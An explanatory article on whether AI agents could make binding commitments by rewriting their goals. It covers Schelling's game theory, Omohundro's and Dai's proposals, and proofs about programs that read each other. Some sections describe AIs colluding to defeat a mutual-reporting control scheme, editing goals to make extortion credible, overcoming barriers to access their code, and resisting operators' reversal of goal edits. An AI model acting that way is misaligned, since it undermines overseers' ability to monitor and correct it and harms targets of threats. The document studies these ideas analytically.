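# Self-modification as a way for AI agents to make binding commitments: the early assumption and what language-model agents can do instead

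## Credible promises and threats, and the parts of a language-model agent

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own goals, code or weights (the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how a language model responds to a given input). Some writers on AI risk have treated it as a possible commitment device, meaning anything that removes or penalises the option of going back on one's word. Such a device would address an old problem in bargaining. An AI agent that says what it will do tomorrow can choose again when tomorrow comes, and it may then gain more by breaking its word than by keeping it, so others have reason to doubt what it says. From about 2008, several writers assumed that an advanced AI could solve this by rewriting its own goals and showing others the result. Whether the language-model agents of 2026 can do anything similar depends partly on how they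 work and partly on what makes a commitment credible.

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe the speaker will carry out, even when doing so will leave the speaker worse off. The standard account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to constrain an opponent can depend on the power to bind oneself, so a bargainer with fewer options sometimes does better than one with more.

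The game of chicken is the simplest case. Two drivers race toward each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both die. In a 1965 passage quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who gets up to speed and then throws the steering wheel out of the window. A driver who still has a wheel can shout "I won't swerve", but everyone knows that driver will prefer swerving to dying when the moment comes. A driver without a wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to give way. Kahn added that this works only if the other driver is watching and isn't throwing out a wheel at the same time.

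Schelling gave the example of a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Calling $16,000 his final offer achieves little if the seller knows that he would still gain by paying $19,000. Suppose the buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer comes out ahead by making some of his own options worse.

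### Two games

Two small games show the problem precisely. In both, the players meet once and care only about the payoffs shown, so neither player has a reputation to protect.

The prisoner's dilemma is about promises. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In an equivalent version, two traders, A and B, agree to swap goods by post, and each can send the goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

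| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although an honest swap would give them 3 each. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a trader who plans to send an empty box has good reason to promise a full one.

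B needs to promise to cooperate if A does and to defect otherwise. If B promised to cooperate unconditionally, A would send an empty box and get 5. Suppose A posts first and B can see what arrives before responding. B would gain 2 by cheating an honest A (5 instead of 3), so B will keep the promise if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2. A then gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. If they post at the same moment, both need to be able to make binding promises, as Schelling noted of a game with the same structure.

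The threat game models extortion. A threatener demands something from a target, who complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to punish.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 4 | −4 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −1 | −10 |

The solution starts from the last move. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 1 by punishing and nothing by backing down, so it backs down. The target can work this out in advance. It will lose nothing by refusing and 4 by complying, so it refuses, and both end with 0. Making the punishment harsher, for example −1,000 instead of −10, wouldn't help, because the threatener still wouldn't carry it out. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits the economist Reinhard Selten with later formalising Schelling's ideas about credible threats,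 and this backward reasoning is central to Selten's version.

Schelling reserved the word "threat" for cases where the speaker would rather not do what he says he will do. If the speaker stood to gain from punishing the target, announcing the punishment would only be a warning, and the target would have no reason to doubt it.

Adding a penalty of more than 1 for backing down makes the threatener prefer to punish a refusal. The target then gets −10 for refusing and −4 for complying, so it complies. A target that is unsure and puts the chance of punishment at *p* loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so it should comply when *p* is above 0.4. The threatener also takes a risk, because a target may refuse by mistake or without understanding the threat, and the punishment then happens. With these payoffs, a threatener bound to punish gains on average if the target complies more than one time in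 five.

The ability to commit adds 4 to the traders' combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. In the threat game, it only moves 4 from one player to the other and creates a chance of serious damage. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects something similar among advanced AI systems, where credible commitments could stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but could also make threats worth making.

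### Control, permanence and verifiability

Schelling wrote that the buyer's incentive in the house sale has been "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed". The three adverbs correspond to three tests for any commitment device. The agent must be able to make the change itself (control), others must be able to check it (verifiability), and it must be hard for the agent or anyone else to undo (permanence).

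People in functioning legal systems have so many ways to bind themselves that control is easy to take for granted. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which later became a chapter of the book, pointed out that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling's example of someone without such a device is a kidnapper's prisoner. The kidnapper would like to let the prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but no court will enforce that promise and both of them know it. Even a sincere intention to stay silent doesn't help the prisoner unless he can bind himself to it. The best Schelling could suggest was that the prisoner confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper.

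Commitment is more complicated when one party acts for another. Schelling also imagined a purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has excellent reason to believe that the agent won't go higher. But the board set that limit, and if the talks turn to delivery dates, the agent cannot create a new one. The commitment is therefore the principal's (the person or organisation an agent acts for), and the agent still fails the control test.

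How binding a commitment is depends on how much it would cost to undo. The seller can try to undo the buyer's $5,000 bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it. If the third party declines, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments of this type only shift the negotiation to the third party, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to deal. Betting with many people would help the buyer, since the seller would have to find and pay off all of them.

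Threats are harder to make permanent than promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, once A has posted real goods, only B wants to escape B's promise, and A will insist that B keep it. In the threat game, once the target has refused, both sides would rather the threatener back down (0 and 0) than punish (−1 and −10), so neither wants the threat enforced. This is why Schelling thought that a threat should leave as little as possible to the threatener's later judgment. If the target can see a loophole, it can expect the threatener to use it.

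A device that nobody can check is worse than useless, because the agent gives up flexibility and gets nothing in return. Leskelä mentions Soviet systems, presumably built during the Cold War, that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. Such a system might pass the tests of control and permanence very well, but it deters only an enemy that knows about it, and the Soviet government told outsiders little about it.

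It is hard to tell whether a promise is sincere. The online essay *Precommitments* illustrates this with a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. In the essay's version, the driver can read faces perfectly. A traveller who always does whatever benefits them most at the time will have no reason to hand over the money once safe in town. The driver would see this and leave, but would give a lift to a traveller who keeps promises. If the driver couldn't read faces, the two travellers would look alike, and the honest one might die too. The essay argues that where nobody can read faces, promises support cooperation only if breaking them has real consequences, such as a lawsuit or a lost reputation.

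Checking also takes some effort from whoever does it, and Leskelä infers that commitments to cooperate may be easier to establish than commitments to extort. A trading partner will gladly inspect a promise that benefits it. The target of a threat gains nothing by helping the threatener prove that the threat is real, and may do better by refusing to look. Crude automatic devices are an exception because anyone can understand them at a glance. They suit destructive threats, but they are too simple to represent most of the contracts two parties might want.

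### The parts of a language-model agent

*Precommitments* observes that any commitment an AI makes has to exist somewhere in its programming. A language-model agent has only a few places where a commitment could be, and different people control them. One example is an agent that buys office chairs for a company, negotiating with a supplier by email.

The core of the agent is a language model, which consists of weights and a procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the calculation produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights, which in ordinary use then stay the same for every request and user. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, normally keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to customers, who send text and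 get text back. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy.

The context is the text the model works from when it runs. For the chair buyer, this would include the company's instructions ("forty chairs, no more than $6,000"), any earlier notes, the supplier's emails, and whatever the model has already written in the session. All the information the model can use is in its weights or its context, so the same model, with different contexts, can drive a hard bargain in one deployment and answer homework questions in another. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, writes most of the standing instructions, sometimes on top of rules from the developer. Outsiders also contribute, because the supplier's email becomes part of the context as soon as the agent opens it.

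A model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold is the ordinary software that makes the model an agent. It assembles the context, runs the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request in an agreed format, say to send an email, the scaffold sends the email, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. The deployer either writes the scaffold or gets one from the developer or another vendor. Whoever operates the scaffold can stop the loop, limit how many times it repeats, or require a person's approval before certain actions.

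Tools are the actions that the scaffold makes available, such as searching the web, editing files, running code or making a payment. The deployer chooses the tools and supplies their passwords and spending limits. Many tools also depend on somebody else's system. For example, the chair buyer's payment goes through a bank, which applies its own checks.

A language-model agent's memory is less like human memory than the word suggests. When a session ends, its context is lost unless the scaffold has saved it. Persistent memory is stored text that the agent writes in one session and the scaffold shows to the agent in later ones, often a file of notes or a database that the scaffold searches for relevant entries. Writing "promised the supplier a second order in March" does not change the agent's weights, and the note affects what the agent does in March only if the scaffold puts it back into the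 context. The deployer, or a company it pays, runs the storage, and whoever administers that storage can read, change or delete the note.

In this example, the company buying chairs is both the deployer and the principal. The supplier is neither, and it normally sees only the agent's emails. The deployer and the principal can also be different parties, as when a travel website runs a booking agent on behalf of its customers.

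## 2008 to 2014: an AI that rewrites its goals so that others believe it

The idea that an AI could make others believe it by changing its own goals first appeared in the literature on AI risk as an exception to a rule. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect their goals from change, because an AI can judge a new goal only by its present one. An AI that loves books, for example, would refuse to be changed into one that wants to burn them, because it can foresee that its future self would destroy what it now values.

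Omohundro described an AI's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The AI picks the action that leads to the highest number on average, and it can normally score highest by leaving the function unchanged. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk about the paper, lists three exceptions, all of which arise because a computer has to store the function physically. An AI might have the odd goal of making its own stored function read zero. It might find the function so bulky that deleting the unused parts is worthwhile. Or it might be in a conflict with someone who can read the stored function and will act on it.

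Omohundro thought the conflict case more interesting than the others and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. The AI adds a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and then reveals its new preferences to its opponent. An opponent who believes the AI has these preferences has a reason not to attack.

### A taste for revenge

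In the threat game, the threatener loses 1 by punishing a refusal, so without an edit it would back down. The new term must therefore give the AI more than 1 for punishing a target that has refused. A target that can see the edit expects −10 if it refuses and −4 if it complies, so it complies. Measured by its original goals, the AI gets 4 instead of 0, without punishing anyone.

The term must apply only after a refusal. If the AI valued punishment in general, it would also punish a target that complied, and the target would then do better to refuse, getting −10 instead of −14. Omohundro's example was defensive, with retribution meant to deter an attack, but an AI that can edit itself for this purpose can make the same edit to back up a demand.

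Promises work in much the same way. If trader B in the prisoner's dilemma is an AI, it can add the necessary penalty to its own goals, which must be more than 2 for cheating a partner who has cooperated. A can inspect the edit and safely post first.

If the traders post at the same moment and only one has edited its goals, that one ends up worse off. Suppose A gives itself a penalty of more than 2 for any defection. A will now cooperate whatever B does, so an unedited B sends an empty box and gets 5. A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the edit. Each AI therefore wants to see the other's edit before making its own.

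Omohundro's rule about goal protection helps explain why the edit would last. Once the revenge term is in place, the AI judges any proposal to delete the term by a utility function that includes it. If the target refuses, the edited AI prefers punishing to backing down, so it counts the deletion as a loss. The term therefore stays in place unless the AI arranged beforehand for something else to remove it.

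Verifiability is harder. Omohundro wrote in the 2008 paper that the opponent must believe the revelation, and that this "introduces additional complexities". These are serious in the threat game, where an AI that only pretends to have the revenge term also gets 4 if the target complies. If the target refuses, the pretender can back down and get 0, while an AI that really made the edit will punish and get −1 by its original goals. Pretending is never worse and sometimes better, so a target that knows this should ignore any display that a pretender could also put on.

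By 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had generalised the idea. An AI could make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal (something it values for its own sake), instead of adding a new term for each deal, and let others verify the change. Bostrom had in mind an agent that misses out on good deals because its partners can't trust it. This one edit would cover all its later threats as well as its promises.

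In slides from 2009, Omohundro listed some possible ways to let others verify an edit, under the heading of social contract technology. An AI could reveal its source code and utility function, or sign formal contracts. He also listed systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do, and escrow agents (third parties that hold assets until agreed conditions are met) with proven limits of the same kind. He wanted AIs to monitor one another and to punish those that failed to punish. He presented all of these ideas as headings and gave no designs for them.

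Omohundro had also noticed a reason why AIs might not want others to see inside them. A 2009 abstract from his company, Self-Aware Systems, describes superintelligent rivals that make their own structure as complicated as possible, so that competitors waste resources trying to sense and predict it. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give all sides a reason to seek peace. But these AIs would have made themselves hard to read, and they would have to undo that before anyone could check a change to their goals.

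### Building a successor together

In July 2008, a few months after Omohundro's talk, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way for AIs to cooperate that mostly avoids the need to look inside an existing mind. Dai's post to the SL4 mailing list on advanced AI, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), began with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on what economists call agency costs, which come from having to keep the merged company's managers and staff working for the owners' interests.

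Dai argued that AIs could merge without the lasting agency costs. Two AIs would build a third whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, then give it all their information and assets. The new AI would need no supervision because its utility function would be the one its makers had agreed on.

With equal weights, a successor to the two traders would add up their payoffs. An honest swap totals 6, a swap in which one side cheats totals 5, and two empty boxes total 2, so it would carry out the honest swap. A successor to the two players in the threat game would never punish, because punishment totals −11. But the total is 0 both when the target complies and when the threatener backs down, so equal weights don't settle who should get the 4. A merger can enforce an agreement, but the AIs still have to bargain over its terms. When a reader raised this in 2009, Dai replied that he was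 trying to eliminate the courts, not the bargaining.

Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during construction than to prove what source code an existing AI is running. He mentioned this only in a parenthesis, without spelling out the reasoning, which is presumably that an existing AI controls its own hardware, so it can display one program while running another or hide a second copy. If two AIs build a machine together, each can watch every part and every line of code go in.

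Tim Freeman, another participant on SL4, proposed using supervised construction to let a single AI prove what its code is. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a particular program. A and B jointly monitor the construction of a new machine to confirm that it runs that program. A then gives the new machine everything it owns and shuts down, so B doesn't need to know what code A was running.

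Dai took this up in 2009 and pointed out that a merger needs only one more step, in which B also shuts down and hands over its resources. He called the technique secure joint construction. It would enforce agreements as a court does, but without a trusted third party. He agreed with one critic that he was simply assuming the necessary technology would exist.

The same critic asked who would hand over their assets first, since if A transfers everything and B then keeps its own, A has lost. Dai's answer was to program the successor so that if only one AI transfers its assets, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have. It carries out the joint plan only when it has both sets of assets, so neither AI risks anything by going first. This works for assets that a successor can use as well as the original owner could. It is less clear that it works for assets such as legal privileges and obligations,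 which depend on whether outsiders accept the successor as the same party.

Participants in that discussion also modeled the merger as a small game. Each player submits a joint plan for what both players will do and a fallback move for itself. If the plans match, the joint machine carries them out; otherwise, each player's fallback takes effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit "we both cooperate" with defection as the fallback. A player who submits any other plan will face a defector and get at most 1 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to deviate.

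They found that binding plans of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. (Proofs about program equilibrium, in which programs read each other before playing, reach similar results.) In the threat game, the threatener can guarantee itself 0 by backing down if refused, and the target can guarantee itself −4 by complying. Peace, with 0 for each, and successful extortion, with 4 for the threatener and −4 for the target, both meet this condition, so the same technology could reliably enforce either one between two AIs.

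### When a weighted average isn't acceptable

Dai soon found cases in which two AIs would refuse to merge in the way he had first described. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (September 2008), he imagined one AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and another that scores 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Each scores 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if, for example, they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

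Suppose a joint successor would have a 99% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 98% chance if it pursued staples. If it weights the two goals equally, it will always choose paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Tossing a coin between the two projects would give each AI nearly an even chance, and both might accept that. But the successor would score the coin toss at 98.5%, the average of the two options, which is less than the 99% for paperclips. An AI that follows standard decision theory will never strictly prefer a lottery to the best of the outcomes in it.

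In Dai's other example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock and disagree about the combination. Each is 90% sure of a different one. An attempt costs $1, which would be worth 2 units of utility if spent on something else, and the contents are worth 3. Separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2, so each will try. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance. It expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt, so it doesn't try. Both AIs would expect to lose by merging, so they don't merge.

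A later suggestion was to draw the weights by lottery before the successor begins its work. The successor would then have an ordinary utility function, and the staple AI would have had its fair chance. The AIs would have to hand over their assets before the draw, because the loser would otherwise want to withdraw. Dai himself moved to cooperative game theory, which assumes that agreements can be enforced and studies which ones every party has reason to accept. So his examples don't rule out mergers, but they show that "a weighted average of both goals" was too simple a description of what the AIs would agree to build.

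### From one merger to a single AI

In the July post, Dai concluded from this argument that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no serious rivals. If any two AIs are better off merging than trading, the same should be true of the merged AI and its next partner.

Dai was less sure about minds that can modify themselves but can't merge. A group of them could agree that each member will rewrite itself to pursue a shared utility function. Dai thought this would work as well as merging if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. But as groups combine, fewer outsiders remain to do this, and when only two groups are left there are none. He therefore expected the process to stop before it produced a singleton. In his account, self-modification in the strict sense was the weaker method because it needed a third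 party, whereas two AIs that build a new machine together can check it themselves.

The argument matters for safety because one way to control powerful AIs is to set them against each other. Suppose a company runs two AIs and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. This can put the AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where both are better off if neither reports than if both do, but each gains by reporting. The company is relying on the AIs being unable to make each other a binding promise of silence. If each can rewrite its goals to value silence, and can check that the other has done the same, the company learns nothing. This is collusion, in which AIs cooperate against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties. Omohundro recognised this danger, writing in the monitoring section of his slides that society must prevent certain kinds of collusion and limit the power of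 any individual.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gave a different reason to expect AIs to cooperate unusually well. Large groups of people struggle to act together even when they want the same thing, because each member can benefit while leaving the work to others. Sotala pointed out that someone could build digital minds with no self-interest. Many copies of one mind, all with the same goals, would have no reason to cheat each other and would not need to enforce cooperation. Uploads (human minds copied into software) might form a "superorganism" whose members accept deletion as long as other copies survive.

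This is a good argument about copies, and it requires no self-modification or proof. It lends much less support to pacts between rivals, which start with different goals and must overcome the suspicion that copies can avoid. A phrase like "perfect cooperation" covers both cases, but a company worried about collusion would need different precautions for each. Using AIs from different makers might help prevent collusion between copies but wouldn't stop rivals that can make binding deals.

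Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the possibility of a pact to a much wider audience. In one chapter, Bostrom considers whether a world that starts with several superintelligent systems would stay that way. He thought a singleton might still emerge, either because one system gained a decisive advantage from a further leap in technology or because the systems united by treaty.

### Doubts at the time

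Shulman, whose idea lay behind Omohundro's revenge example, also made one of the early arguments that AIs might prefer cooperating with humans to fighting them. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win and also has less motive to fight, because fighting would mean giving up whatever it could get by cooperating.

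Let *S* be the value to the AI of successful aggression, *F* the value of failed aggression and *C* the value of cooperation. If aggression succeeds with probability *p*, it is the better choice for the AI only when *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *C*. With *S* = 100, *F* = 0 and *C* = 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of winning. If humans can raise *C* to 90, it needs a better than 90% chance. Shulman suggested that humans build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AIs could get by cooperation and by conquest.

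In that proposal, the humans have to make a believable promise, because an AI that expects people to withdraw the offer once they feel safe should put a lower value on *C*. Shulman's reasoning also leaves room for collusion, since a pact with other AIs would raise *p*. But it undermines the step from "AIs could make binding deals" to "AIs would make them with each other and against us", because humans may have something to offer too.

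Another objection held that the idea of committing oneself by editing code is confused. It arose in an online argument about a baron who blackmails a countess and might rewrite himself to guarantee he carries out his threat. The objector said that a program's original code already determines what it will do in every situation, including whether it will rewrite itself. On this view, the countess should respond to the original code, because the rewrite adds no new fact and the edited code matters only as evidence about the original.

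A defender of the idea replied that programs obviously can change themselves. A program can alter its own file, recompile it and run the result, and from then on a different program decides whether to punish. This reply seems right but incomplete. If the new program really is in charge, the countess has to deal with it, however it came to exist.

But the defender also conceded that if the countess is wise and won't pay even an edited baron, the baron can foresee this and will leave his code alone. In the threat game, he would get −1 by editing and 0 by not editing. The countess, though, would lose 10 by refusing an edited baron and only 4 by paying him, so her refusal needs to be as credible as his threat. If both can edit themselves, the advantage goes to whichever one the other believes is already committed, and the ability to self-modify doesn't determine which one that is.

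### What the argument needs

The proposals for an AI to edit its own goals all make five assumptions: the AI can access its own code, it understands that code, its goals are explicit enough to edit, its changes will last, and observers can verify them.

Omohundro expected AIs to get access to their own machine code whether or not their makers allowed it. In the talk, he said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to that access as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing itself, it might build other agents to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. This assumes an AI already capable enough to defeat its makers' precautions. The workarounds also suit self-improvement better than commitment. A helper or an added layer may make an AI smarter, but the original AI still has its old goals and can switch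 the addition off, and an opponent who inspects it will see this.

Sotala noted that a mind also has to understand its own architecture well enough to tell which modifications make sense. Designers could build an AI to be easy to understand, and it might be able to read its own design documents, but an upload could find this much harder. Sotala also took seriously the possibility that intelligence has no compact theory and is closer to a collection of special tricks. An AI could still test changes on thousands of copies of itself and keep the ones that behaved well. That might be enough to improve its pattern recognition, but it is weaker support for a threat, because the target has to trust that the AI will behave as it did in the tests on the one occasion that matters.

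To add the revenge term, an agent also needs an explicit utility function. Omohundro accepted that the first AIs might have goals buried implicitly in complicated algorithms, but thought they would make them explicit before modifying themselves. He argued that economic pressure also pushes agents toward explicit utility functions. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it. A consistent utility function removes this weakness.

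*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that real agents can only approximate this ideal, because working out the expected utility of every action takes too much computation. An agent without a utility function might also judge it dangerous to adopt one, since a strict maximiser will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an agent which doesn't expect to meet clever exploiters loses little by being somewhat inconsistent. Agents do face pressure towards explicit goals, but it may stop well before an AI has a clear list of goals to which it can add another.

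An AI that protects its goals is less likely to reverse an edit to them, but this gives less assurance that the edit will last if someone else can restore an earlier version. Omohundro answered that a powerful AI would resist such interference, which again assumes that the AI has more power than the people who run it.

Verification had the least support. Freeman and Dai described a procedure that two AIs could follow if they could inspect a machine completely while building it, and Omohundro listed kinds of proof and hardware that might help. His slides also included a roadmap in which people would need AIs to design these systems and would first have to trust those AIs.

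## 2009 to 2016: proofs about programs that read each other before playing

Well before Omohundro and Dai wrote, economists and computer scientists had started to study mathematically whether reading each other's code, and knowing it was genuine, would be enough for two AIs to cooperate. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the simplest answer back to papers from 1984 and 1988. The general theory came from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz.

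In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing a move. A computer then runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it outputs a move. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's early work on computers, in which a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that later writers call CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

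Suppose both traders from the postal swap hand in CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs send the goods and each trader gets 3. If trader A hands in a different program, B's program defects, and A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. The same is true for B. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing only their own. CliqueBot lets the traders make the conditional promise they were missing, even if they post at the same moment and never meet again.

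### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz also proved a general result of the type game theorists call a folk theorem. Programs can sustain any outcome the players can reach, with or without randomising their moves, provided the outcome gives each player at least its security level, or floor. The same condition applies to the joint plans in a merger.

The proof extends CliqueBot. Both players hand in the same program text, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If the texts match, both follow the plan. If one player hands in something different, the other's program punishes that player by holding it to its floor. The plan gives each player at least its floor, so neither gains by deviating.

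In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst B can do to A is defect. A's best reply is to defect too, which gives A a payoff of 1. The same holds for B, so the floor is 1 for each trader. The honest swap gives each trader 3, which is above the floor. An outcome in which A always sends the goods and B never does is ruled out, because A would get 0, which is below the floor.

But many unequal outcomes pass. Suppose the plan is for A always to send the goods and for B to send them half the time. On average, A gets 1.5 and B gets 4. A would do worse by handing in a different program, because B's program would then defect and A would get at most 1. So the method that makes an honest swap stable can also make this unequal one stable.

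### Merging and reading code

In 2009, Dai conjectured that AIs able to read each other's code could reach exactly the same agreements as AIs able to merge. Participants in the online discussion of his merger proposal proved this for two players, using their game of joint plans and fallback moves.

Two AIs can turn any stable agreement to merge into a pair of programs. Each AI submits a program that follows the plan if the other program's text matches its own and otherwise plays the fallback. Conversely, when two programs are in equilibrium, each AI gets at least its floor, since it could otherwise switch to a program that ignores the other and secures the floor by itself. The AIs can therefore submit a joint plan with the same outcome, with fallbacks that hold a deviator to its floor.

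Dai's paperclip and staple AIs could hold a fair lottery by merging, because the merged AI could toss one coin and act on the result. Two separate programs have no shared coin, so the participants' solution was for each AI to pick 0 or 1 at random and include the number in its program. The programs then add the numbers, and an even total means paperclips while an odd total means staples. As long as one AI picks fairly, the result is fair whatever the other does. But the AIs have to hand in their programs at the same moment, because one that saw the other's number first could choose its own to win. Otherwise, Dai thought, the programs would need some cryptographic way to generate a shared random number.

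The equivalence is only about which agreements would hold, not how the AIs reach one, and it doesn't make either technology more plausible. Dai proposed to get both from supervised construction, so if that is impossible, his method can't produce either.

### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot is brittle. If B adds just a comment to its code, the texts differ and both programs defect. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AIs managing funds for different charitable causes might need quite different code, so identical text may not be an option. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to compile it in advance.

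It would be better to look at what the other program does. The obvious method is to run it, but if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used proofs instead. The paper came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk. Their basic program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can also be used to prove facts about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers.

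FairBot cooperates only after proving in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will too. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by taking its goods and sending an empty box in return.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is much less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it might seem that both searches should fail. They succeed because of a 1955 result by the logician Martin Löb.

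The notation □*P* means "there is a proof of *P*". The statement □*P* → *P*, which seems harmless to accept, means that if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true. Löb's theorem is that whenever the axioms prove □*P* → *P*, they also prove *P*.

Let *a* be the statement that trader A's FairBot cooperates and *b* the statement that trader B's does. The argument then has four steps:

1. B's program cooperates if there is a proof that A's will, so □*a* → *b*. Likewise, □*b* → *a*.
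2. A proof of "*a* and *b*" contains a proof of each, so □(*a* and *b*) → (□*a* and □*b*).
3. Together these give □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*a* and *b*". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let *c* be the statement that both programs cooperate, so step 3 becomes □*c* → *c*. Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that amounts to "if there is a proof of this sentence, then *c*", or □*S* → *c*. Suppose there is a proof of *S*. The proof can be checked from the axioms, so □*S* is also provable. Combining *S* with □*S* gives a proof of *c*, and by step 3, *c* is then true. So if there is a proof of *S*, then *c*. This is the meaning of *S*, so the reasoning is itself a proof of *S*. Since *S* has a proof, *c* follows.

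Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could safely have defected and scored 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

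PrudentBot's extra check needs stronger axioms than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that FairBot's search fails requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's check uses a version with that consistency added as an axiom.

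### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues let their agents search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. They expected versions with a limit on proof length to behave the same way. Critch (2016) proved this for FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

Critch's FairBot looks for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. With a small limit, two copies defect because even the simplest proof doesn't fit. With a large enough limit they cooperate, although it might seem that each would use up its whole budget waiting for the other. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do in this case, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

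His version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement *p*(*k*) that depends on the limit *k*. Here the statement is "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof within the limit. Then *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold.

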